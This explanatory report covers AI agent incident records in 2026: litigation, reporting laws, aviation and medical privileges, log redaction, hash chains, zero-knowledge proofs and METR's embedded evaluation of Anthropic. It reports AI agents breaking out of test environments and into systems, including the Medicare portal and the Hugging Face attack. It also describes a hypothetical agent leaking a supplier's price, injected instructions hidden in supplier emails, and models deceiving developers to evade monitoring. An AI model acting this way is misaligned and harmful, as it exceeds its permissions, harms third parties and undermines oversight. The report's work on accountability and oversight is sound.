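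Another lawsuit suggests that staying quiet offers limited protection. In November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California court. As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of leading models that had publicly disclosed a containment failure, according to KQED, but Google and Meta were sued too. The introduction to the nonprofits' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' general warnings about AI. It quotes a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms and Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. Securities law requires companies to warn investors about serious risks, so Anthropic could hardly have left that warning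 out.

### A lawsuit over reading the log

A company can also face a claim for letting outsiders read its records, even if it publishes nothing. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that it misled users about their privacy because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The two users still need a judge's permission to sue on behalf of others.

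If the theory succeeded, it would matter to anyone who oversees AI agents. The manufacturer might hire a contractor to read flagged transcripts, which contain emails from suppliers' employees. Those employees have no account with the manufacturer and never accepted any terms of use, so the manufacturer might have even less consent than OpenAI does.

California accuses OpenAI of monitoring its agents too little, while the ChatGPT users object to how it reviews their chats. A company can try to satisfy both by saying in advance who may read its records and why, and by giving contractors only the transcripts they need. According to Law360, the users allege that OpenAI misled them about the review and that they did not consent to it. A notice that contractors may read some conversations would address much of that complaint, but it might make people more reluctant to use the service.

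### The costs of staying silent

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In November, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government was planning tougher measures. The dates do not show how long OpenAI had known, but the government might judge a company that failed to notice a breach for months almost as harshly as one that noticed and said nothing.

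Hiding an incident can also be a crime. After hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, the company paid them $100,000 and kept the breach secret for a year, although US regulators were already investigating its security. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the states. In 2022, a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the regulators and concealing a crime. He probably would not have been charged over the hack alone.

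Staying silent can also prolong a company's exposure to lawsuits. Many US states pause the time limit for suing while a defendant conceals the wrong. If the manufacturer told C about the leak now, C would have to sue within a few years. If it hid the messages, C might still be able to sue after discovering them a decade later.

#### Incident reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The law now requires some developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the developers of the most powerful models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

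The law's narrow definition of a reportable incident covers deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model or from unauthorized access to its weights, as well as harm from the catastrophic risks the law lists. KQED reports that OpenAI therefore did not have to disclose the Hugging Face attack, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test the company was running.

That exclusion applies only to a fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, so a lawyer could argue that any deception of OpenAI during it is not excluded. The state would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

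New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law applies to the manufacturer, which does not develop such models, and neither gives developers immunity from lawsuits over what they report.

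SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from public records requests. This reduces the risk that a report will alert potential claimants or reveal a supplier's secrets. But the Office of Emergency Services can pass the reports to other state agencies, so a developer has to assume that the attorney general may read them. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that publishes a reassuring account but files an alarming report may therefore face a claim that the published account was misleading.

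### Using the log as a defence

A detailed log can also help the manufacturer by giving it evidence for claims it could otherwise only assert. If C sued over all twelve messages, the transcripts might show that C had already lost three of the orders because it could not deliver in time. They might also show that B's emails contained hidden instructions to reveal rivals' quotes, which would let the manufacturer shift some of the blame.

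Such records are more important in California because the state has ruled out a simpler defence. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The manufacturer could not escape liability there by saying that nobody had told the agent to reveal C's price.

AB 316 does not make the manufacturer automatically liable, because C would still have to prove its case, including that the leak caused its losses. The law expressly lets a defendant raise other defences and present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was partly at fault. The manufacturer might argue that the developer had recently changed the model in a way no customer could have anticipated. To support this, it would need the model version, the instructions and the earlier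 transcripts in which the agent kept quotes secret.

The law refers to harm to "the plaintiff", so it is less clear how it applies when the state sues on behalf of the public. But California makes much the same argument against OpenAI without relying on the law. Its complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's records could help it rebut that claim if they show that its staff had good reason to trust the test environment, but they could support the claim if they show that staff ignored warnings.

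### How other fields protect candour

Aviation and medicine have partly separated learning from punishment by limiting how courts and regulators can use certain records. In both fields, people who were harmed can still obtain some of the evidence.

| US protection | What it shields | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit voice recorders | The accident investigators' copy of the recording, and any part of the transcript that they have not published | The published transcript, flight data and wreckage. A judge can also release more if a fair trial requires it |
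| Aviation Safety Reporting System | The reporter's identity, and the report itself from use in most enforcement by the aviation regulator | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and any case that someone can prove with other evidence |
| Patient safety work product | Reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for an outside patient safety organisation | Medical records, bills and other material that the hospital keeps separately |

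The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, may not release cockpit recordings to the public, but it publishes the parts of the transcript that bear on the accident. In a lawsuit, a judge first listens to the recording or reads the unpublished transcript in private, and can release it under restrictions if the other evidence is not enough for a fair trial. Claimants suing for damages can use the factual reports of NTSB investigators but not the agency's conclusions about the cause, so they have to argue about blame themselves.

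The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., while approaching to land on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

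The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports the next year. It removes names before sharing reports with the FAA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it from someone else and records the violation. The programme does not give airlines immunity from passengers' lawsuits.

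The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a legal privilege that generally keeps hospitals' patient safety work product out of subpoenas, discovery and trials, except in some criminal cases. A patient can still get the medical record, but usually not the hospital's own analysis of an error. Hospitals and patients have disputed what the privilege covers. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use it to withhold reports of medical errors that state law required the hospital to keep.

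### Whether AI incident records need similar protection

The best argument for protection is that one developer's disclosure can help others find the same problem. Anthropic searched its records and found its three break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI's lawyers had persuaded it to say nothing, Anthropic's incidents might have stayed undiscovered for months. Developers use similar tests and agents, so they can run into the same problem, as TWA and United did when they flew towards the same mountain.

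Evidence from computer security also suggests that fear of lawsuits makes investigations worse. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches. It reports that lawyers often took charge of investigations to keep the findings confidential, and sometimes told the technical experts not to write a report or recommend improvements. The interviews cannot show how common this is, but they explain why a company might prefer to know less. An AI developer could respond similarly by telling its engineers to search fewer transcripts or to leave their conclusions out of the log.

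Legal protection might also make outside investigations more open. Anyone suing OpenAI can try to use METR's findings against it, which gives the company a reason to limit what METR sees or publishes. If claimants could not use an independent investigator's conclusions in lawsuits, as they cannot use the NTSB's, a developer would take less risk by allowing an investigation. It would still redact some material to protect trade secrets.

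The argument against the privilege is that it could leave victims of an AI agent without evidence. Crash investigators have wreckage and radar data as well as the voice recording, but when an agent misuses somebody's data, the operator's log may be the only record of why it happened. If the privilege covered transcripts, C might know that B had suddenly started to undercut it but be unable to prove why.

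The existing protections also fit large AI companies poorly. NASA's programme mainly protects individuals who admit to unintentional errors, and it excludes accidents. It collects reports resembling a near miss, such as an agent trying and failing to leave its test environment, but not an attack on another company that lasted more than two days. The limits on disclosing cockpit recordings work because the NTSB has the legal power to obtain them and a duty to investigate. METR had neither, and saw only what OpenAI agreed to show it. If developers got the same secrecy without such an investigator, they would be under less pressure to explain what happened.

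OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed serious incidents without special immunity, which suggests that companies don't always need legal protection to do so. But they are only two companies, and they may become more cautious if California wins.

A narrower rule would avoid much of the harm. It could protect the analysis a company writes after an incident, and reports of near misses, if the company sends them to a body that does not enforce the law. Claimants could still obtain the transcripts, and a company that destroyed or falsified them would lose the protection. At the manufacturer, the rule would cover the engineers' memo on why the agent revealed C's prices, but not the twelve messages. A 2022 federal act already draws a similar line for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Litigants cannot use a company's report to the US cybersecurity agency, or documents created only to prepare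 it, but they can still demand the company's other records.

Such a rule would not have settled the dispute between California and OpenAI. The attorney general might not have been able to use protected incident reports, but could still have demanded the underlying transcripts. OpenAI would have had to decide how much to hand over, and the state would have needed a way to read the transcripts it received.

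## Giving reviewers less than the whole log

Few reviewers need a whole transcript. If supplier C complains about losing the bearings order, the reviewer has to check whether the purchasing agent chose the cheapest offer that met the requirements. A few lines of the log can be enough for that, but it is harder to give a reviewer who isn't allowed to see the rest good reason to believe those lines.

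### Starting from the reviewer's question

To check the agent's choice, a reviewer needs the requirements, every quote the agent received and the order it placed. The requirements here were 4,000 sealed bearings by 20 March. The quotes and the order fit in a small table, in which the delivery dates for A and C are invented.

| Supplier | Price each | Delivery | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €3.40 | 14 March | None |
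| B | €3.10 | 16 March | 4,000 bearings, €12,400 |
| C | €3.55 | 19 March | None |

An extract like this might take 200 tokens, compared with 150,000 for the transcript. Extracts for all 2,000 daily runs would come to about 300,000 words, which one person could read in 20 hours. A program could check them in seconds and pass on only the orders that didn't go to the cheapest offer.

Someone first has to decide what "cheapest" means. If B charged €1,500 for delivery and A delivered free, A's offer would cost €13,600 in total and B's €13,900. The agent would have made the wrong choice, and the table would not show the mistake.

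The extract can also be used to answer only one question. If the agent had told B what C had quoted, and B had then come down to €3.10, the table would look the same. A reviewer looking for leaks needs the messages the agent sent to B. The manufacturer therefore still needs the full log for questions it did not foresee.

The manufacturer cannot simply send this table to C, because it contains A's and B's prices.

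### Why hiding names often fails

Supplier C could still identify its competitors if codes replaced the suppliers' names. C knows its own quote, so if only three companies sell these bearings, the other two codes must stand for A and B. C could then work out which is which from a delivery date or a familiar phrase in an email.

Even if the prices are removed as well, a log that still compares them can reveal what the winner quoted. If an entry shows that the winner was 4% below the second-best offer, a supplier that came second with a quote of €100 can work out that the winner quoted €96. A losing supplier that quoted €100 but doesn't know its rank can work out that the winner quoted at most €96, because the second-best offer can't have been higher than its own.

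Codes are riskier still when the same code stands for the same supplier throughout the log. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov studied film ratings that Netflix had published without subscribers' names. They found that eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the subscribers in the data. A supplier knows the dates and sizes of far more than eight of its own orders. Once C works out from one order that "Supplier 2" is B, it can follow B's business through the whole log. The manufacturer could use new codes in every transcript, but then a reviewer could not see whether the agent had drifted towards one supplier.

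Heavier redaction removes the evidence. To keep B's price from C, the manufacturer would have to delete the unit prices, the order total, the percentages and any remark about who was cheapest. It might also delete the delivery dates, because they help identify the suppliers. The remaining log would show only that the agent asked for three quotes and placed an order, which C already knew. OpenAI had a similar problem with its sample of ChatGPT conversations, which the judge called unusable after 19 billion redactions.

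Redaction works best when the secret information is irrelevant to the reviewer's question. A reviewer comparing prices does not need the password to C's ordering site or the buyer's surname, so the manufacturer can remove both without weakening the evidence. The manufacturer needs another method for secrets that are themselves the evidence, such as the prices here.

### Summaries and how to check them

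The manufacturer could send C one sentence: "The agent received three quotes that met the deadline and chose the cheapest." It reveals little except that C was not the cheapest. But C has to trust whoever wrote it and cannot tell what they left out.

The purchasing agent is a poor choice to write the summary, because it is likely to repeat any mistake it made during the run. An agent that overlooked B's delivery charge will report that B was cheapest. A second AI model might notice the charge, but it can make its own errors, as METR's AI readers did in the Hugging Face inquiry. An employee may write the summary with a possible lawsuit in mind.

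A summary needs checking for both unsupported statements and omissions. A checker can pick statements from the summary at random and look for the log entries that support them. If 300 statements all hold up, the error rate is below about 1% by the rule of three. This can't reveal omissions, so the checker also has to read some transcripts in full and see whether the summaries left out anything important.

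Software can do part of the first check. In *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), every claim in an agent's answer gets a receipt. The receipt records where the claim appears, the source passage and version paired with it, and a code computed from the agent's steps up to that point. If someone attaches a genuine quotation to a different claim, or moves it to a different run, the codes no longer match.

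The researchers tried 1,280 such substitutions, and the receipts exposed 1,275. Receipts also caught 99% of attempts to move a claim to where it did not belong. An ordinary citation stored next to an ordinary log caught only 18% of those attempts, or 23% when the citation and the log shared a run number. Creating and checking a receipt took about two milliseconds per run.

A claim with a valid receipt can still be false. Hu and colleagues used a simple test that counts the words a claim shares with its source, and it accepted all 16 claims they had designed to fool it. A claim that "B was not the cheapest" shares most of its words with a source that states the opposite. A stricter test still accepted about 7% of unsupported claims. The scheme also relies on the software that records the run. If that software stored the wrong price, a claim based on that price would still have a valid receipt.

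### Recording events in a fixed form

An operator can have its software write a short entry of a fixed type each time something important happens, instead of condensing free text afterwards. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft from the company Brightbeam AI, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a common format for work that people and agents share. It has standard events for actions such as assigning a task, requesting a review, approving, rejecting and escalating. When a person changes an agent's output, the event includes the exact change and the reason for it.

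For the bearings order, the record might consist of the assignment, the request for approval, the buyer's signed approval and the order. If the buyer had cut the quantity to 3,000, an auditor would see both quantities and the buyer's explanation, which might otherwise exist only in a chat message. The format also records whether a person declined to decide or never answered. At a company whose system approves requests automatically after two hours, an auditor could use this to list every order that went through without an answer.

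A program can sort and count such events, which makes a large log much easier to handle. But the record omits anything that has no event type. B's hidden instruction to prefer supplier B would not appear in it, just as it would not have appeared in the Soei ledger. An event record is therefore useful for checking whether people followed a procedure, but little help in explaining why an agent did something unexpected.

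CHAP does not specify who may read what. Its nine requirements include evidence that people can replay and verify without depending on one vendor, but none covers keeping information from some participants. Shahid and colleagues leave identity checks and access policies to other systems. At the manufacturer, a record of a corrected price would contain both the old and new prices, and someone would still have to keep it from A and C. The June 2026 version is also still a public draft. Its designers consider it ready for experiments and early pilots, but advise anyone who needs stability to wait for version 1.0.

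### How a hash chain exposes later changes

A reviewer who receives an extract or an event record may worry that the company changed its log after the complaint. Hashes can help. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and the same text always gives the same code. Changing one character gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

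The manufacturer could link the eight entries of the bearings transcript as follows:

1. The software computes the hash of the first entry. Call it H1.
2. It joins H1 to the second entry and hashes the two together to get H2.
3. It continues in the same way, so that the last code, H8, depends on all eight entries.
4. Someone outside the company stores H8.
5. Months later, a reviewer computes the codes again from the log and compares the result with the stored H8.

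B's quote is the fourth entry. If someone has changed €3.10 to €3.01, the reviewer's version of H4 will be different, and so will every code after it. The reviewer can therefore detect the change without having seen the original transcript.

*Halo-record*, a free program by the developer Brian Kuan, builds such a chain from an agent's tool calls, data access and approvals. The chain is not enough if the company holds the only copy (Zorz, 2026). The company could delete the records of an embarrassing day and recompute all the later codes, and the new chain would pass every check. This would be quick, since an ordinary computer can hash the manufacturer's whole daily log in seconds.

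The remedy is step 4, in which a witness the company does not control regularly stores the latest code and the number of entries. The more often it does so, the less time anyone has to rewrite the log unnoticed. Kuan plans to pay for the project by running a witness service, so he has a reason to stress the need for one, but the argument holds whoever the witness is. Supplier C could be the witness, because a code reveals nothing useful about the other suppliers' business. According to Zorz, most early users are engineers and security researchers trying the program out.

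Even with a witness, the chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the software recorded B's quote as €3.50 from the start, the chain would preserve the mistake. The chain also cannot show that the first entry was the first thing that happened, or that the software recorded every quote. To check any of this, the reviewer needs a record from outside the chain, such as the suppliers' own copies of the quotes they sent.

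Hash chains are compatible with a deletion schedule. After six months, the manufacturer can delete an entry's text and keep only its hash so that later hashes can still be verified, although the remaining hash can itself be a risk.

### Why a bare hash does not hide a price

A cryptographic commitment is a short code that fixes a record's content without showing it. The manufacturer might give C the hash of B's price and promise to show an auditor the price if there is a dispute. The hash would stop the manufacturer from changing the price later but would not keep it secret.

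A price of up to €10,000 has only a million possible values in cents. C can hash €0.01, then €0.02, and so on until a hash matches. A laptop can do this in about a second. If C assumes that a bearing costs between €2 and €4, it has only about 200 prices to try.

To prevent this, the software joins a long random number to the price before hashing. A 256-bit number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values for each price, so C can't try them all. To reveal the price, the manufacturer gives the auditor both the price and the random number, and the auditor checks that together they hash to the code.

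Each price needs its own random number. If the manufacturer used the same one for all three quotes, an auditor who received it to check one price could work out the other two. The manufacturer must also store the numbers safely, because without them it can't prove which prices it committed to. Halo-record, which keeps hashes and redacted summaries in place of the original values, protects a price only if the price is hashed together with something unpredictable.

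The manufacturer can make a separate commitment for each field of the table, then open different fields for different readers. It could open C's quote for C, who could check that the manufacturer recorded €3.55, and open all three quotes for an auditor. C would then have some confidence in the record but would still depend on the auditor for the comparison.

### Proving the comparison without showing the prices

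A zero-knowledge proof can remove that dependence. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that B's price was no higher than A's or C's.

The proof needs a commitment that allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. In a Pedersen commitment, the code for a price *p* is *gᵖhʳ*, where *r* is a secret random number and *g* and *h* are public values. Anyone can divide the code for A's price *a* by the code for B's price *b* without knowing either price. The result, *gᵃ⁻ᵇ* multiplied by a power of *h*, is a commitment to the difference *a* − *b*.

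The manufacturer now has to prove that the hidden difference is not negative. It writes the difference in binary, commits to each digit, and proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together the digits represent the difference. A's price is 30 cents above B's, and 30 is 11110 in binary. Twenty digits are enough for any difference up to about €10,000, and a negative number can't be written in this form. C checks the proof and learns that B was no more expensive than A, but doesn't learn the difference in price. The manufacturer then does the same for C's price. It can prove in a similar way that B's delivery date was before the deadline.

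Bulletproofs, a method for such proofs that Benedikt Bünz and colleagues published in 2018, can show that a hidden number is in a given range with a proof that is smaller than a kilobyte and takes a fraction of a second to produce. The manufacturer would need a few minutes of computing a day for two comparisons in each of 2,000 runs. Getting the suppliers to agree on a format and paying a specialist to check the software would cost more.

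Proving that an AI model produced a certain output takes far more computation. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could do this for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Faster methods may exist by now, but leading models are much larger, and the purchasing agent processes 150,000 tokens in each run. Such a proof would show only that the model wrote "B is cheapest", so reviewers would still need another way to check whether that was true.

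The proof that takes less computation covers only the numbers in the commitments, which could be false. The suppliers can solve this by making and signing the commitments themselves when they quote. Supplier C could then check that its own commitment was in the comparison, but not whether the manufacturer had left out a cheaper fourth offer.

Repeated questions can also reveal the secret. If C could ask for a proof that B's price was above or below any figure it chose, it could halve the range each time and find the exact price among a million possible prices in 20 questions. The manufacturer should therefore agree on one fixed question in advance. For a single complaint, an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement would be simpler than a proof. Proofs make more sense when the manufacturer has to show thousands of times a year that it applied the same exact rule.

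### Access without publication

A proof cannot settle questions that have no exact rule, such as whether a model's reasoning was reckless or whether a company took a warning seriously. Somebody has to read the evidence, and the company may agree to this only if the reader keeps much of it private.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators would instead examine the material inside the company and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

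The six members of the METR team work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

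OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded assessment to the work of supervisors inside banks, but the terms are quite different.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | US bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
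| Basis | The company's voluntary commitment | Agreements with the company | Federal law |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | All of the bank's affairs, with the power to question staff under oath |
| Publication | METR publishes. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Assessors publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Examination reports are generally secret, and the bank may not publish them either |
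| Power to force changes | None | None | Regulators can issue binding orders and fines |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and METR is not independent enough. An accountant might have to turn down an audit over ties like those METR itself has acknowledged: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

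The criticism about staff is hard to dismiss, but neither a large staff nor legal authority is enough to guarantee effective oversight. When JPMorgan Chase lost billions of dollars on trades in London in 2012, the *New York Times* reported that about 110 federal examiners worked inside the bank, and they did not prevent the loss. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Depositors had not seen those warnings because bank examinations are secret. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, but it can tell the public about its concerns, which a bank examiner usually can't.

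Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, also said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If nobody else can repeat a test, readers have only the evaluator's word for the result.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

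METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up and said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

The public can see some of the reasoning. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into one index, and METR calculated that this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

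METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic redacted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

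This doesn't happen in every assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked. This is probably because a company can often discuss a safety risk without revealing how it trains its models, whereas the reasons for its fast progress are what competitors want to know.

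#### What readers can conclude

Readers can be fairly sure that METR holds the view it published and that Anthropic does not dispute it. White (2026) wrote on Anthropic's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a committee of the British Parliament, that the company broadly agrees with the conclusions. Anthropic's agreement is only modest support for those conclusions, because it had the same private evidence and has an interest in how fast it appears to be moving.

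Readers will find it much harder to judge whether METR is right. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. An honest evaluator's word would have been enough if the evidence had been a single clear measurement, but here the conclusion depends on METR's judgement, which readers can't test. The published figures alone support a weaker claim, that progress at Anthropic has probably sped up by anywhere from a little to threefold.

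About six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, set a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra wrote that outsiders will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence lets other companies copy what works, lets outside scientists take part, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra thought METR's Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard, although METR had not published the prompts it gave its AI readers. The November assessment is much further from it.

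The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. In a letter on 4 December, White refused to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information, but accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. White called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Private access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic's public risk report acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.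 The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public text could not have made this correction. A friendly evaluator might not have made it either, which counts somewhat against Gyges' view of METR.

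Two inexpensive steps would make such reports easier to trust. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the same evidence and publish whether it agrees with METR, so the conclusion would not rest on one team's judgement. The two organisations could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the unredacted report now, such as a hash, and release the text in a few years, when it would be less useful to competitors. Readers could then check that the text had not been changed.

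### Matching the methods to the problems

An accountant could fill METR's role at the manufacturer. C and the manufacturer would choose the accountant together, so that C had less reason to suspect the accountant of favoring the manufacturer. The accountant would look at all three quotes and the agent's messages to B, then tell C whether B's offer was the cheapest and whether the agent had leaked C's price. The manufacturer would need A's and B's permission if their confidentiality agreements did not already allow this review.

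Even under this arrangement, C could still demand the transcripts in a lawsuit, and perhaps the accountant's notes. US law lets banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else, but an AI company that shows its lawyers' analysis to a private evaluator cannot count on the same protection.

| Method | Size | Secrecy | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
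| Extract for one question | Very helpful, if the question is the right one | Hides unrelated material, but not the prices being compared | Reveals less that someone could sue over, but may look selective |
| Redaction | No help, and adds work | Good for passwords and names, poor for prices that readers can work out | Lowers the risk of breaking a confidentiality agreement, unless it fails |
| Summary | Very helpful, but someone has to check it | Good, if the writer leaves out figures and comparisons | Can serve as an admission, or mislead if it is wrong |
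| Structured event record | Helpful, because programs can sort it | Limited, since events can contain prices and names | Proves approvals, and also proves that one was missing |
| Hash chain with an outside witness | No help | Reveals no text, but a bare hash of a price is easy to guess | Helps to show a court that nobody altered the log |
| Commitment with a random value | No help | Strong until the holder opens it | Fixes the evidence early, but a court can still demand the original |
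| Zero-knowledge proof | Helpful for exact rules, no help with judgements | Strong, if the question is fixed in advance | May settle a complaint without disclosure, but does not replace discovery |
| Access without publication | Moves the reading to someone else, who needs time and AI readers | Good, if the reviewer keeps the secrets | Creates findings and notes that a claimant may demand |
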